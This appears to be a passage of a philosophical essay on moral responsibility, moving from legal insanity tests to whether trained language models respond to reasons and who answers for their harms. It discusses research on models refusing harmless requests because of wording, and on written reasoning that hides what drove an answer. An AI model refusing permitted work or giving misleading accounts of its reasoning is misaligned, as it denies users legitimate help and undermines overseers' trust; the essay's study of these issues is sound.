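Criminal courts have to decide such cases without waiting for philosophers to agree. The main Anglo-American tests ask about different capacities:

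| Test | When mental illness excuses the defendant | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| M'Naghten rule (England, 1843) | He didn't know what he was doing, or didn't know that it was wrong | Receptivity |
| Irresistible impulse | He couldn't control what he did, even if he knew it was wrong | Reactivity |
| Model Penal Code (United States, 1962) | He lacked "substantial capacity" to appreciate that his act was wrong or to obey the law | Either |
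| Kansas rule (*Kahler v. Kansas*, 2020) | He didn't have the state of mind that the crime requires | Neither, directly |

English judges set out the M'Naghten rule after a jury acquitted Daniel M'Naghten, who had shot the prime minister's secretary while suffering from delusions of persecution. The rule would not excuse Watson's compulsive drinker or the thief, because both know what they are doing and that they shouldn't. Some American courts therefore added a test of irresistible impulse. A prosecutor could challenge a kleptomaniac's defence by asking whether he would have stolen the scarf with a policeman beside him. This question tests for weak reactivity, and it has the same fault as the burning-house example.

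The American Law Institute, which drafted the Model Penal Code, avoided this problem by asking whether the defendant lacked "substantial capacity" to control their conduct, not whether they had lost all control. A lawyer could in principle use this test to defend a compulsive washer who might have refrained in an emergency. The test fits what is reported about impaired control by Pickard and by Heilig and colleagues, but jurors must decide how much capacity is substantial.

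Many legislators lost confidence in tests of control after a jury in 1982 acquitted John Hinckley, who had shot President Reagan. The American Psychiatric Association warned that experts couldn't reliably tell whether a person was unable to resist an impulse or just didn't resist it. In 1984 Congress removed control from the federal insanity test but kept the question of whether the defendant could appreciate what he was doing or that it was wrong. Fischer and Ravizza also require more receptivity than reactivity, but their reasons concern the capacities themselves, whereas Congress worried about what a court could find out.

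An earlier case, *Powell v. Texas* (1968), illustrates the difficulty. Leroy Powell, on trial for being drunk in public, testified that he couldn't control his drinking. The prosecutor got him to agree that he had taken only one drink that morning because he had to be in court. Powell's own lawyer then got him to agree that he had stopped because he had no money for another. He may have stopped in response to a good reason, or he may just have lacked the opportunity to drink more. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction.

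Kansas went further than Congress and stopped treating a defendant's inability to tell right from wrong as a separate defence. James Kahler, who had killed four members of his family, argued that this violated the Constitution. The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three in 2020. In dissent, Justice Breyer compared two men with severe delusions. The first kills a person because he thinks the victim is a dog. The second knows that his victim is a person, but thinks that a dog has ordered him to kill. In Kansas only the first man has a defence, since he didn't intend to kill a human being. The second man's receptivity to moral reasons may be just as badly damaged, but the court can take that damage into account only when sentencing him.

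Psychopaths rarely succeed with an insanity defence under any of these tests. They know that assault is illegal, so they "know" that it is wrong in at least one sense. They seem to have a better chance under the Model Penal Code's word "appreciate", because Levy's psychopath can state the rule against hurting people without seeing the point of it, but the drafters excluded any abnormality that shows itself only in repeated criminal or antisocial conduct. A psychopath would therefore need other evidence that he can't appreciate moral reasons, and the studies from Blair onwards don't yet provide a reliable way to get it.

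## Whether trained AI systems respond to reasons

Researchers can test whether a language model, an AI system that produces text in reply to text, behaves differently when one fact changes. They can send it the same request a thousand times, change one detail, and send it a thousand times more. A court can't rerun a defendant's evening this way, so the model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent is in some ways easier to study than the thief or a psychopath. It is still harder to tell whether the model responds to reasons, because people disagree about whether such a system has reasons for anything it does.

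### How training fixes a model's dispositions

A language model contains a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which determine how it turns input text into output text. It processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the program running the model picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

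Training begins with text that people have written. A program compares the model's prediction of the next token with the actual one, then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual one more probable. Keshet (2026) explains in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that the model always continues the human text at this stage, never its own earlier guesses. After enough passages, it can continue almost any text plausibly, including dangerous text.

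Developers then train the model on its own behaviour. Typically, the model writes several replies to a request, people or another AI system rate them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make replies like the best-rated ones more probable. The raters may apply principles the company has written. *Governing AI through character*, a study of the AI company Anthropic's public texts, calls it "moral compression" when developers turn varied and disputed moral views into a principle, label or score. Developers need to do something like this to rank examples, but it leaves out much of the disagreement.

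A trained model's weights usually stay the same while people use it. A user can influence the rest of a conversation, because the model receives the earlier messages each time it replies, but the next user starts with the same weights. If those weights make a refusal practically certain, the model has a fixed disposition to refuse, at least until its developer retrains it.

Ratings of this kind reward the reply, not the process that led to it. A model that refuses because the instructions could be used to kill people gets the same rating as one that refuses because the request contains the words "nerve agent". So if we know that a company rewarded refusals, we can't tell from that alone which process its model acquired.

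### Three meanings of "it could not have answered otherwise"

Someone who claims that the model could not have answered otherwise may mean that the computation was deterministic. Given the weights, the request and the settings, only one reply could follow. This is true if the program always picks the most probable token. If it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, which engineers call sampling, the reply also depends on random numbers. (Computers usually generate these by a deterministic procedure too.)

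The claim may instead be that any other answer had almost no probability. Suppose that the reply must begin with "Sorry" or "Sure", and that the model gives "Sorry" a score 7 points higher. A standard formula turns this difference into a probability:

P("Sure") = 1 / (1 + e^(7/T))

*T* is the temperature, a setting that engineers choose. At a temperature of 1, the model begins with "Sure" about once in 1,100 replies. At 0.5 it does so about once in 1.2 million, and at 2 about once in 34. (The scores are invented.)

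Finally, the claim may be that complying was not an option for the model as an agent, given what it believed and wanted. The witness's friends mean something like this when they say she couldn't have lied. This claim makes sense only if the model is an agent with beliefs and desires.

Some of these claims can be true while others are false. A program that always picks the most probable token may give "Sorry" a probability of 51%. Its reply is determined, although a trivial change in the request's wording might reverse it. If another program samples at random and gives "Sorry" a probability of 99.9999%, the weights and the request don't determine its reply, but it will hardly ever comply. We can't infer from either figure what the model could have done as an agent.

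Random sampling also gives the model no control by itself. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 makes the model about thirty times as likely to begin with "Sure", but no better at distinguishing requests it should answer from those it should refuse. A model that answered dangerous requests whenever a coin landed heads would have a real alternative every time, but it would have less control over the outcome than a model that never answered them. Critics raised the same problem about Kane's businesswoman.

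### List's three conditions

If randomness doesn't provide the relevant kind of alternative, its absence may not take one away. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that an AI system could have free will even if its algorithms are deterministic, provided that it meets three conditions:

1. **Intentional agency.** It acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
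2. **Alternative possibilities.** It has different courses of action to choose from.
3. **Causal control.** Its beliefs, desires or intentions make the difference to what it does.

List decides whether a system meets these conditions by asking whether we explain its behaviour best by assuming that it does. He adapts this method from Daniel Dennett, who used the term "intentional stance" for explaining a thing's behaviour by its beliefs and goals. Dennett defined an intentional system as anything we can usefully predict in that way, whereas List treats the success of such explanations only as evidence of agency, much as the success of explanations that mention gravity is evidence that gravity exists.

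List thinks that some AI systems may well have beliefs. Training only rewards a model for predicting text, but an accurate internal map of the world helps it do that. He cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found that language models form representations of space and time that hold up when the wording of the prompt changes.

On List's view, the second condition follows fairly directly from the first, because we explain an agent's choice by assuming the agent had options. For example, we ask why a self-driving car drove through a junction rather than stopping. These options are what List calls agential possibilities, so there can be several of them even if the billions of small operations inside the system allow only one outcome.

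List uses two tests for the third condition, and we can apply both to a refusal. The first is whether the model would have answered if it had not represented the request as dangerous. The second is whether it would also have refused a similar request that it represented as dangerous. If the answer to both is yes, this representation made the difference, and an explanation that mentions it is more informative than a list of the operations that implemented the representation.

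List doesn't attribute free will to a chess computer, because we can explain it just as well by a rule that leads from each position on the board to the next. He suggests that some AI systems may be too complex for anyone to explain without mentioning agency. But if researchers found a short mechanical rule that predicted all of a model's refusals, the case for its agency would be weaker, even though the model hadn't changed. List can accept this, since evidence about a thing can change when the thing doesn't, but it means that our present ignorance of how models work is only weak evidence that they are agents.

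The model may also have no alternative in List's sense when it refuses to help make a nerve agent, since its goals may leave it only one thing to do. List would probably say, as he does of Luther, that the model could comply by abandoning its values, but the model can't change its own weights.

List doesn't infer that AI systems are morally responsible, because he thinks responsibility requires both free will and moral agency, which includes the capacity for moral thought. He thinks great apes probably have free will but not moral agency.

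### Keshet's objection

Joseph Keshet denies that current language models have even the agency that List describes. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does.
2. Such an agent must have intrinsic intentionality and be able to regard its actions as its own.
3. Language models have neither.
4. So language models aren't morally responsible for what they do.

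A state has intrinsic intentionality if it is about something for the system itself, not only for people who interpret it. If a woman thinks there is a dog in the yard and there is none, she is mistaken. A thermometer that shows 22°C in a freezing room is faulty but not mistaken, because only its users take the reading to be about temperature. Keshet thinks a model's text is like the thermometer's reading, because the model has learned which tokens tend to follow others, and nothing endorses the result when the program samples from the probabilities. He says the same of models that write out several lines of reasoning and select the best, since they generate and select these lines by the same statistical means.

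Keshet is right that sampling an output isn't the same as choosing it. List could agree, because he doesn't base alternatives on randomness or unpredictability. They disagree over whether the usefulness of attributing beliefs to a model is evidence that it has them. Keshet thinks such attributions only help us predict what the model will do.

Keshet's reply to compatibilists is less convincing. He argues that because statistical correlations govern a model's behaviour, it lacks the control that comes from responding to reasons. But electrical signals govern what happens in the witness's brain, and she still responds to reasons. A process learned from statistics might respond to the danger in a request or only to its vocabulary, and we can't tell which just from knowing that the process is statistical. Keshet also writes that sampling plays no part in training. That is true of the first stage,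 but when developers train a model on ratings of its own replies, the model has usually produced those replies by sampling.

Keshet notes that a model may state that people ought to keep their promises and later justify breaking one, without being able to reconcile the two. People do this too, but they can often recognise the conflict when someone points it out. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, likewise holds that a commitment is more than a disposition to comply, since it involves accepting criticism and trying to do better. Fleig-Goldstein proposes that a system shows commitment when it changes its strategy as its limits change, so that it keeps doing as well as they allow. Engineers could measure this, but a system might manage its limits very efficiently in pursuit of a goal it has never questioned.

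Scepticism about current systems doesn't depend on Keshet's view of meaning. In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) argues that a moral agent needn't be conscious and that AI systems could be moral agents in principle, but still concludes that existing systems lack mental states and have only a minimal level of the competence that moral agency requires. Experiments can at least partly test whether a model has that competence.

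### Changing the facts and changing the wording

In February 2026 the philosopher Joshua May, researchers at Google DeepMind and others published a plan in *Nature* for testing whether AI systems are morally competent. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a news site of May's university, they distinguish performance (giving morally appropriate answers) from competence (giving those answers on the basis of morally relevant considerations). They recommend varying both morally relevant and irrelevant details in the same question. Whether a lie protects a surprise party, for example, affects how wrong it is, but the day of the week on which somebody tells it does not.

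The researchers also want questions that models haven't met before, because models have absorbed many published moral problems and discussions of them. One of their own questions involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, similarly argue that existing tests mainly check whether a model's verdicts match people's.

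We can use this approach to test for receptivity and reactivity, the capacities to recognise reasons and to act on them. Suppose a housing charity uses a model to answer messages, and a man asks for Mrs Hall's new address. A note in her file records either that she has agreed to share it with him or that she moved to get away from him. His message is either plain ("Could you send me Mrs Hall's new address?") or alarming ("I need to track down Mrs Hall. What's her new address?"). Testers give each of three models all four combinations of note and message, 100 times each. The table shows how often each model refuses, and all the numbers are invented.

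| File and message | What the model should do | Always refuses | Discriminates | Follows the wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She agreed, plain | Give the address | 100 | 4 | 5 |
| She agreed, alarming | Give the address | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| She fled, plain | Refuse | 100 | 94 | 10 |
| She fled, alarming | Refuse | 100 | 98 | 95 |

We measure the effect of the facts by subtracting the refusals when she agreed from those when she fled, for each wording, and averaging the two differences. For the discriminating model this is ((94 − 4) + (98 − 10)) / 2 = 89 points. We measure the effect of the wording in the same way, but keep the facts the same and compare the two wordings, which gives ((10 − 4) + (98 − 94)) / 2 = 5 points. For the model that follows the wording, the effect of the facts is 5 points and the effect of the wording is 85 points. For the model that always refuses, both effects are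 zero.

If the testers had used only cases in which Mrs Hall fled, the model that always refuses would have had the best score. But nothing in her file would have made it give the address, so it isn't even weakly responsive to the reasons for doing so. The discriminating model refuses by a process that would usually have led it to give the address if she had agreed.

The testers could investigate why the first model always refuses by asking it separately whether Mrs Hall's agreement is a good reason to give the address. If it answers yes 97 times out of 100, it seems to recognise the reason but fail to act on it, like the thief, whereas if it answers yes only 3 times, it seems to lack receptivity. But as with Fischer and Ravizza's imaginary interview, a right answer doesn't show that the model recognises the reason when it handles the message.

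The test needs adjusting for the nerve agent, because hardly any fact about an ordinary user would justify giving the instructions. Testers can instead ask related safe questions, such as which treaty bans nerve agents or what first aid a victim needs. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses pairs of this sort, in which both requests concern the same event or institution, but one asks for a factual explanation and the other for advocacy. It also puts alarming words in harmless contexts, such as "shoot" in a competitive game. If the model answers the safe questions and refuses only to give the instructions, its refusal responds to what the user is asking for.

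### Evidence from needless refusals

Real models sometimes refuse a request because of its wording rather than its meaning. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, studied eight models with published weights. They took harmless prompts that each model refused and replaced one word with a synonym that had no association with harm. This lowered refusals by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing a word that they expected to have no influence changed refusals by at most 2 points.

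These figures show how much a single word can matter, rather than how much a typical word does, because the important word was chosen by a procedure designed to find it. The tests also used only prompts that the models already refused. The largest model had 27 billion weights, which is small by current standards, so leading systems may do better.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues added a single disturbing word, such as a slur or a sexual term, to the end of 20 harmless prompts that one model almost never refused. These words raised refusals by 37 points more than neutral words did. In nearly all of these refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request, so it may have responded sensibly to a request it had misread. That explanation fits the synonyms less well, because they didn't change what the user asked.

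The same researchers measured how such words change the model's internal state before it begins to reply. When they produced this change directly in one model, its refusals of harmless prompts rose and fell with the size of the change. This bears on List's third condition, because if an internal reaction to certain words controls a refusal, it may be misleading to explain the refusal by a belief that the request is dangerous. List could answer that this reaction is the model's representation of danger, and that harmless prompts sometimes trigger it, as a harmless spider triggers Alice's fear.

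Some of this sensitivity comes from the examples used in training. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) finds that models learn to react to harmless parts of harmful requests, such as ordinary events and phrases that ask for help. They are then more likely to refuse harmless questions that resemble these parts. For instance, a model that has learned to refuse a question about stealing documents from an office might become more likely to refuse other questions about offices.

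The replies developers use in training also matter. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares models trained on a standard refusal followed by a reason with models trained on the reason alone. The models trained on the standard refusal began their replies more uniformly, and in about 90% of the cases examined they often relied on cues less connected to the content. The models trained on reasons alone depended more on the meaningful parts of the request and refused fewer harmless requests. Adding a neutral opening that didn't mention safety also produced more needless refusals than giving reasons alone, so the difference didn't come only from the language of refusal.

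That result makes it hard to give one answer for all trained systems. Two companies could each train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and only one of the models might respond to the danger. The result also suggests that including reasons in the training replies can affect what a model learns, although a model can rely on the meaningful words in a request without understanding why they matter.

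Some changes to a question's wording should affect a model's answer. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) asked models whom to blame in a personal dispute. Some of its rewordings left the dispute as it was, while others added persuasive material, such as the narrator's admission that he had behaved this way before. Models tended to treat self-criticism as honest and self-justification with suspicion. A sensible friend might do the same, so a changed verdict after such an admission isn't clearly a failure. Testers should count an effect of wording against a model only after deciding that the new wording gives it no new reason to change its verdict.

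### Whether the stated reasoning drives the answer

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning explains the answer only if the answer depends on it. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes several ways to check this. Researchers can ask for the answer without any reasoning, insert a mistake into the reasoning, rephrase it, or replace it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same with filler, the model didn't need the reasoning. In the case of Mrs Hall's address, testers could insert the false statement that she had agreed to share it. If the model then reasoned that it should release the address but still refused, something other than the written reasoning caused the refusal.

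Researchers also add a hint to a question, find the cases in which it changes the model's answer, and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that in a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, reasoning models revealed their use of hints in only 1% to 20% of cases. It also reports that Young tested 12 models with published weights in 2026 and found that between 39.7% and 89.9% of their reasoning was faithful, meaning that it reflected what produced the answer. The two ranges don't overlap, perhaps because the studies used different models and methods, so neither gives a general rate. In Young's study, a model's training method predicted faithfulness better than its size did.

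*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* also cites a finding that rewarding models only for correct answers made their reasoning 10 to 14 points less faithful without making the answers less accurate. This isn't surprising, because the reward doesn't depend on whether a model's stated reasoning is how it reached the answer.

*Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments on Anthropic's Claude models in which researchers cut a model's reasoning short, added mistakes to it or paraphrased it. The effect on the answer varied a lot between tasks. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also inserts errors into the reasoning, and attributes some of the variation to difficulty. A model that can answer an easy question without reasoning may have to rely on it for a harder one.

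These findings show that we can't take a model's stated reasons at face value. When a model refuses to help make a nerve agent and adds that the instructions could kill people, that sentence is weak evidence that the danger led it to refuse. But the findings don't show that models fail to respond to reasons. Wolf's rescuer jumped into the sea without deliberating, and people often give mistaken accounts of why they did something. If a model's answers change with Mrs Hall's safety and not with the wording, the model is responding to her safety, even if the reasoning it writes has no effect on its answers.

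### What refusal rates leave open

Suppose a thoughtful clerk wrote down the right answer to every message the charity might receive, and a simple program looked the answers up. The program would get a perfect score on the test, but only the clerk would have considered Mrs Hall's safety. The philosopher Ned Block used such a program in 1981 to argue that a system can behave intelligently without being intelligent. No language model can have stored an answer to every possible message, and good answers to new questions are unlikely to come from simple memorisation. But a model may have learned to react to something that has accompanied danger in every case tried so far and won't in the next one.

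Fischer and Ravizza's difficulty of deciding what counts as the mechanism also arises here. A model uses the same weights whether it gives an address, withholds one or writes a poem, so "the weights" is as broad a description as "activity in the brain". Fleig-Goldstein thinks it is unclear how to identify the mechanism behind an AI system's action, or how to tell whether it is sensitive to reasons.

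Researchers can look for parts of a model that affect its moral answers. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) uses 73 pairs of phrases that differ in moral content and end with the words "is morally". In each of 14 models, copying the output of certain components from one phrase in a pair to the other changed the moral answer. These components might be responding to the moral content, to the required judgement, or just to the word "morally", so the study also presents each phrase without that word. Such experiments can show more about what produced an answer than refusal rates can, but we still have to decide how broadly to describe the mechanism.

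Locating the mechanism also would not show whether Mrs Hall's safety means anything to the model. If recognising a reason only means registering a fact and reliably adjusting to it, experiments can provide direct evidence of whether a model does so. Keshet requires more, and Talbert would ask whether the model can judge that her interests count for nothing. If a model gave Mrs Hall's address to the man she fled, she might want to know whether it had judged her safety unimportant or had made no judgement at all, but refusal rates could be the same in either case.

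## Who is responsible for what a trained AI system does

Suppose a housing charity's AI model gives a client's new address to the man she fled, and he turns up at her door. She could reasonably demand an explanation from the charity or from the company that trained the model. Whether she could demand one from the model depends on whether its conduct can be attributed to it and whether it can answer for what it does.

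### Whether trained values can be a model's own

Guidance control requires both responsiveness to reasons and ownership. Varying the note in Mrs Hall's file tests only responsiveness to reasons. To meet the ownership condition, the model would have to see itself as an agent and a fair target of the reactive attitudes, and have evidence for this view.

A company could easily train a model to write "That was my decision, and you are right to resent me for it." The sentence would be poor evidence that the model sees itself as responsible, since training can produce the words without the view. Even if the model does hold the view, the company has implanted it, much as the scientist does in the kind of case Fischer and Ravizza wanted to rule out. The model might still get its own evidence that its choices make a difference, for example by deleting a file and then finding it gone. It is harder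 to say what could show a model that people may fairly resent it, since people themselves disagree about this.

In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic points out that everyone's character comes from somewhere. It hopes that Claude's actions and attitudes can still be a coherent, rational expression of what Claude is, and one that Claude endorses. This is close to Frankfurt's view that people become responsible for dispositions by identifying with them, whoever produced them. But Anthropic also accepts that training on the constitution influences whether Claude endorses it, so it doesn't treat that endorsement as strong evidence that the constitution is right. For the same reason, if one process produces both a value and the model's approval of it, the approval can't independently show that the value is the model's own.

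Children also tend to approve of the values their parents gave them. Developers, like parents, can't foresee everything that what they shape will do, whereas the goddess Diana knew what Ernie would do thirty years later. But this difference in foresight doesn't seem to matter. If Ernie's values are his own despite Diana's perfect plan, a developer's rougher plan can't make a model's values any less its own.

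What happens afterwards matters more. Ernie has thirty years in which to examine and change his values, and a child gradually gains the same freedom. A model can criticise one of its values during a conversation, but the criticism usually doesn't carry over to the next one. Its developer can retrain it at any time. A model fresh from its first training resembles Ernie, because it has never had other values to lose. A careful model that a company deliberately retrained to be careless would be more like Sally, whose values the psychologists replaced overnight.

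### Whether optimising a reward is responding to reasons

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) denies that a system really responds to reasons if its behaviour comes entirely from optimisation against a fixed reward. Like the program that looked up a thoughtful clerk's answers, a model may give the replies a conscientious agent would give, even though its replies are controlled by a sensitivity to whatever earned high scores in training. The difference appears in situations the training didn't cover.

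The "trap" is what Spizzirri calls closure, which happens when a description of human values stops changing in response to the conduct it governs. For example, developers might train an assistant to get users' consent, defined as explicit approval. Over months of friendly conversation, users come to trust the assistant so much that they approve things they would otherwise have refused. The assistant still gets approval every time, but approval is no longer a good sign of consent, and the assistant cannot detect the change. In the terms used for Ruth and Tony, it is no longer receptive to a reason that it once tracked well enough.

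Spizzirri's argument about reasons can be set out as follows:

1. A system that training optimises against a fixed target becomes sensitive to that target.
2. The target is only a stand-in for the values that people care about.
3. So the system's reasons for acting are facts about the reward, not moral considerations.

The third step doesn't follow. If parents reward a girl for honesty with smiles and dessert, she may grow up to care about dessert, smiles, or honesty. A reward influences which dispositions an agent acquires, but the agent may later respond to something other than the reward. Usually no one is scoring a model's replies to the charity's messages. If noticing real danger was the best way to earn high scores, the model may have learned to notice danger.

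Spizzirri would answer that a system is really responsive only if it also deals with people who make moral demands on it, meets the real consequences of what it does, takes part in arguments about values, and can revise its own moral concepts. On this view, adapting within one conversation isn't enough, because the change doesn't last. This seems too strict as a condition of responsibility for each act. A man whose brain injury stops him from forming new memories can't durably revise his values either, but he can see that a joke is hurting someone, and he is to blame if he carries on. However, he formed his values over many years of such experience, so the example doesn't show that an agent could be responsible without any.

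Spizzirri also compares the risks of the two approaches, arguing that adults can watch a child's moral development and step in when it goes wrong, whereas observation can never show whether a closed specification still fits what people value. This exaggerates the contrast, since testers can vary the facts in Mrs Hall's file and discover that a model with fixed weights follows the wrong cues. Spizzirri admits that there are not yet any criteria for telling whether a given system is really responsive or only simulates it well. Until there are, the argument gives a reason for doubt about trained models in general but can't settle whether any particular model is really responsive.

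### Consciousness, commitments and being held to account

The blogger timfduffy argues in *Should we consider LLMs morally responsible for their actions?* that language models meet most of the usual requirements for moral responsibility. They are open to argument, their behaviour depends on weights, context and randomness much as ours depends on genes, environment and chance, and treating them as responsible would probably improve what they do. The exception is consciousness, which may be necessary if responsibility means *deserving* praise or blame. timfduffy doesn't know whether models are conscious and gives less weight to views based on desert.

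Only someone who, like Smart, justifies praise and blame by their effects can give that reply. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, offers a more specific version of the worry. It proposes that there is no point in holding something responsible if other people's reactions can't affect it, physically or mentally. Being affected in this way is necessary for responsibility but not sufficient, since a dog can suffer but isn't responsible for knocking over a vase with its tail. Present AI systems fail the condition, but the chapter leaves open whether future ones will. If a scientist replaced your neurons one by one with microchips that did exactly the same work, it isn't obvious that you would at some point stop feeling pain, so it isn't obvious that a machine could never feel it.

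The condition is plausible for accountability, since punishing something that can't suffer achieves nothing as punishment. It is less plausible for attributability, since we still call dead tyrants cruel even though our opinion can't affect them. Mrs Hall might likewise judge that the model was careless about her safety without wanting it to suffer, provided that a model can be careless. Semler's position that a moral agent needn't be conscious is easier to accept for attributability than for accountability.

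People also take on commitments when they speak. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, imagines a future home assistant sold as a device that needs time to learn. You ask it to turn on the oven at six, it agrees, and you come home to cold food. If a friend had agreed, she would owe you in particular an apology. Philosophers such as Philip Nickel hold that a person or company makes any real promise through the machine, much as a client may make an agreement through a lawyer. Löhr accepts this when the assistant buys something from the company that made it, but not in the oven case, because the company sold a device that makes mistakes while it learns, and it works as advertised. So either the assistant owes you something, which stretches our idea of responsibility, or it never promised anything and we have no proper description of what it did.

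There seems to be a way out of this dilemma, because the assistant's sentence can have a meaning, and can be false or unfulfilled, without anyone having made a promise. We can understand a railway timetable perfectly even when it lists the wrong time for a train, and we don't blame the timetable for the error. We complain to the railway, and if the railway clearly warned us that times might change, we may have nobody to complain to. Resenting the assistant feels natural because, unlike a timetable, it adapts its replies to you, but that doesn't make the resentment fitting.

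Before language models existed, anything that could give reasons for its conduct could also answer for it. *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?*, a forum post, suggests that this is no longer true, because models reproduce the reason-giving by which we used to recognise a responsible agent. A reader commented below the post that models can't make amends or bear penalties, that nobody can rely on their testimony, and that they don't persist as a coherent thing.

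Engineers could remove some of these obstacles, for instance by giving a model a lasting memory and a fund from which to pay compensation. The last obstacle is harder to remove. timfduffy leans towards holding responsible the instance that acted, meaning the model as it runs in one conversation, rather than the model as a whole. But by the time Mrs Hall complains, that instance has probably ended. If she opens a new conversation and gets an apology, it comes from an instance that took no part and knows only what she has told it. Holding the whole model responsible avoids this problem, but then an instance that protected another tenant's address shares the blame. And if the developer responds by retraining the model, that is closer to treatment than to a penalty, and Strawson associated treatment with the objective attitude.

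### The responsibility gap and the objections to it

If the model can't answer to Mrs Hall, she will turn to the people behind it. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that there may be nobody there to blame either, and called this a responsibility gap. In an example that Löhr quotes, an office lift learns from the traffic in its building and adjusts its own program to shorten waiting times. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and her company loses a lot of money because she misses a meeting. Matthias reasons roughly like this:

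1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she could control and predict its behaviour.
2. A machine that changes its own program as it learns can behave in ways that its maker can neither control nor predict.
3. So the maker isn't responsible for that behaviour.

Matthias allowed that the maker might be responsible for something else, such as selling the lift without a proper warning. The gap he described is that nobody is responsible for the particular thing the lift did. Stepping in chewing gum is different, because somebody is to blame for dropping it even if you never find out who.

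Some critics answer that the lift is an ordinary accident, for which we wouldn't expect to blame anyone. Others deny that responsibility requires control at the time. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of a man with epilepsy who knows he might have a seizure at the wheel, drives anyway, has one, and injures a cyclist. He had no control of the car when it hit her, but he knowingly took the risk. An officer who arms a child soldier is in much the same position if the child kills civilians. The chapter concludes that the owner of a self-driving car or the commander who deploys an autonomous weapon can be responsible in this way, because the *kinds* of accident that may happen are foreseeable even when the particular accident isn't.

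We used the same reasoning to blame Tom for the punch he threw when drunk, and it has the same limit. As the chapter concedes, there may still be a responsibility gap when nobody could have foreseen even the kind of harm that occurred. The chapter also argues that a gap might not matter much. Engineers can repair the system so that the harm doesn't happen again, and a community can show respect for a dead soldier with a funeral, even if there is nobody to punish. But the family won't learn from a funeral who decided to use the weapon or why, and bereaved people often want to know that at least as much as they want punishment.

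Maximilian Kiener puts this demand for an explanation at the centre of responsibility. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, starts from Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through no fault of his own. If the driver shrugged and said that the accident had nothing to do with him, we would think him callous. He owes the parents an account of what happened, even if he can say only that he drove carefully and it wasn't enough. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. A person is answerable for a harm if two things are true:

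- she caused it or contributed to causing it;
- she had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind.

Neither condition mentions fault, control or foresight, so a machine's unpredictability doesn't release anybody. Kiener imagines that Carol writes software that speeds up a car when its sensors detect a clear road, and that Dan, the owner, fits tyres that save fuel but grip poorly in the wet. In patchy fog the software mistakes a gap for a clear road, the car accelerates, the tyres slip, and it crashes. Neither cause would have been enough alone. Both Carol and Dan are answerable for the whole crash, because responsibility isn't a pie that gets smaller for each person as more people share it. Testers, regulators and managers may be answerable too. (If Carol had only written a faulty backup system that never came into operation, she wouldn't be, just as Black isn't responsible for what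 Jones does.)

Unlike Matthias, who finds nobody responsible, Kiener finds many people responsible. He admits that this is also a problem, since it is impractical to demand answers from all of them and arbitrary to pick out a few. One solution is for somebody suitable to volunteer to take responsibility, so that the others can fairly hold her answerable.

A defender of the gap can object that Matthias was asking about blame, and that an obligation to explain oneself is much weaker. Kiener replies that when people reliably answer for harm, it is unclear why we would still need blame, unless their answers reveal a fault. This reply is convincing for accidents, but less so for harms that we would certainly blame a person for causing deliberately. If a clerk had sold Mrs Hall's address to the man she fled, she would want more than careful explanations from everyone who had trained the clerk.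 When a model gives the address away, there may be nobody she can blame as she would have blamed the clerk, and to that extent the gap remains.

### From guidance control to meaningful human control

One response to the gap is to design systems so that it doesn't arise. The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on autonomous weapons. Liu and Xu explain in *Human-controllable AI* (2025) that Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the idea a philosophical basis in 2018 by adapting the two parts of guidance control.

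Responsiveness to reasons became the condition they call tracking:

1. Fischer and Ravizza ask whether the process that led to a person's act would have led to a different act if she had had a sufficient reason for one.
2. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask this about a whole system, which may include software, a vehicle and the people who run it.
3. Such a system needn't have reasons of its own, so the reasons that count are those of the relevant people.
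4. A system therefore tracks a reason if it would behave differently were that human reason different.

Ownership became the condition they call tracing:

1. Guidance control requires the agent to take responsibility for the mechanism.
2. A weapon or a car can't do this, so some person has to.
3. She must understand what the system can do, and she must be in a suitable position to answer for it, as Fischer and Ravizza's agent accepts that others may fairly resent her.
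4. The system therefore satisfies tracing if at least one person involved in designing or using it meets both requirements.

"Tracing" means something slightly different here than it did in Tom's case, but the ideas are related, since the person who answers for the harm may have contributed to it long before it occurred.

The charity's three models show that a system can meet one condition without meeting the other. The one that always refuses is easy to understand, so a manager could answer for it, but it doesn't track the charity's reason to help a man whom Mrs Hall has agreed to see. The discriminating model tracks that reason, but it doesn't satisfy tracing if nobody at the charity or the developer has any idea when it will fail. Under guidance control, the same agent responds to reasons and answers for the act. In the adaptation, the system responds to reasons and a person answers for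 what it does, so both conditions can hold even though she never had guidance control of the particular act.

Liu and Xu would match the degree of human control to the risk. An AI system may decide routine matters alone, such as data entry, and may recommend goods or moderate content under supervision, but a person must make the final decision about surgery or weapons, and that decision must actually determine the outcome. Their proposal is sensible for single decisions but hard to apply to AI agents, which carry out long series of actions with software tools, because a series of steps may be harmful even if each step is harmless.

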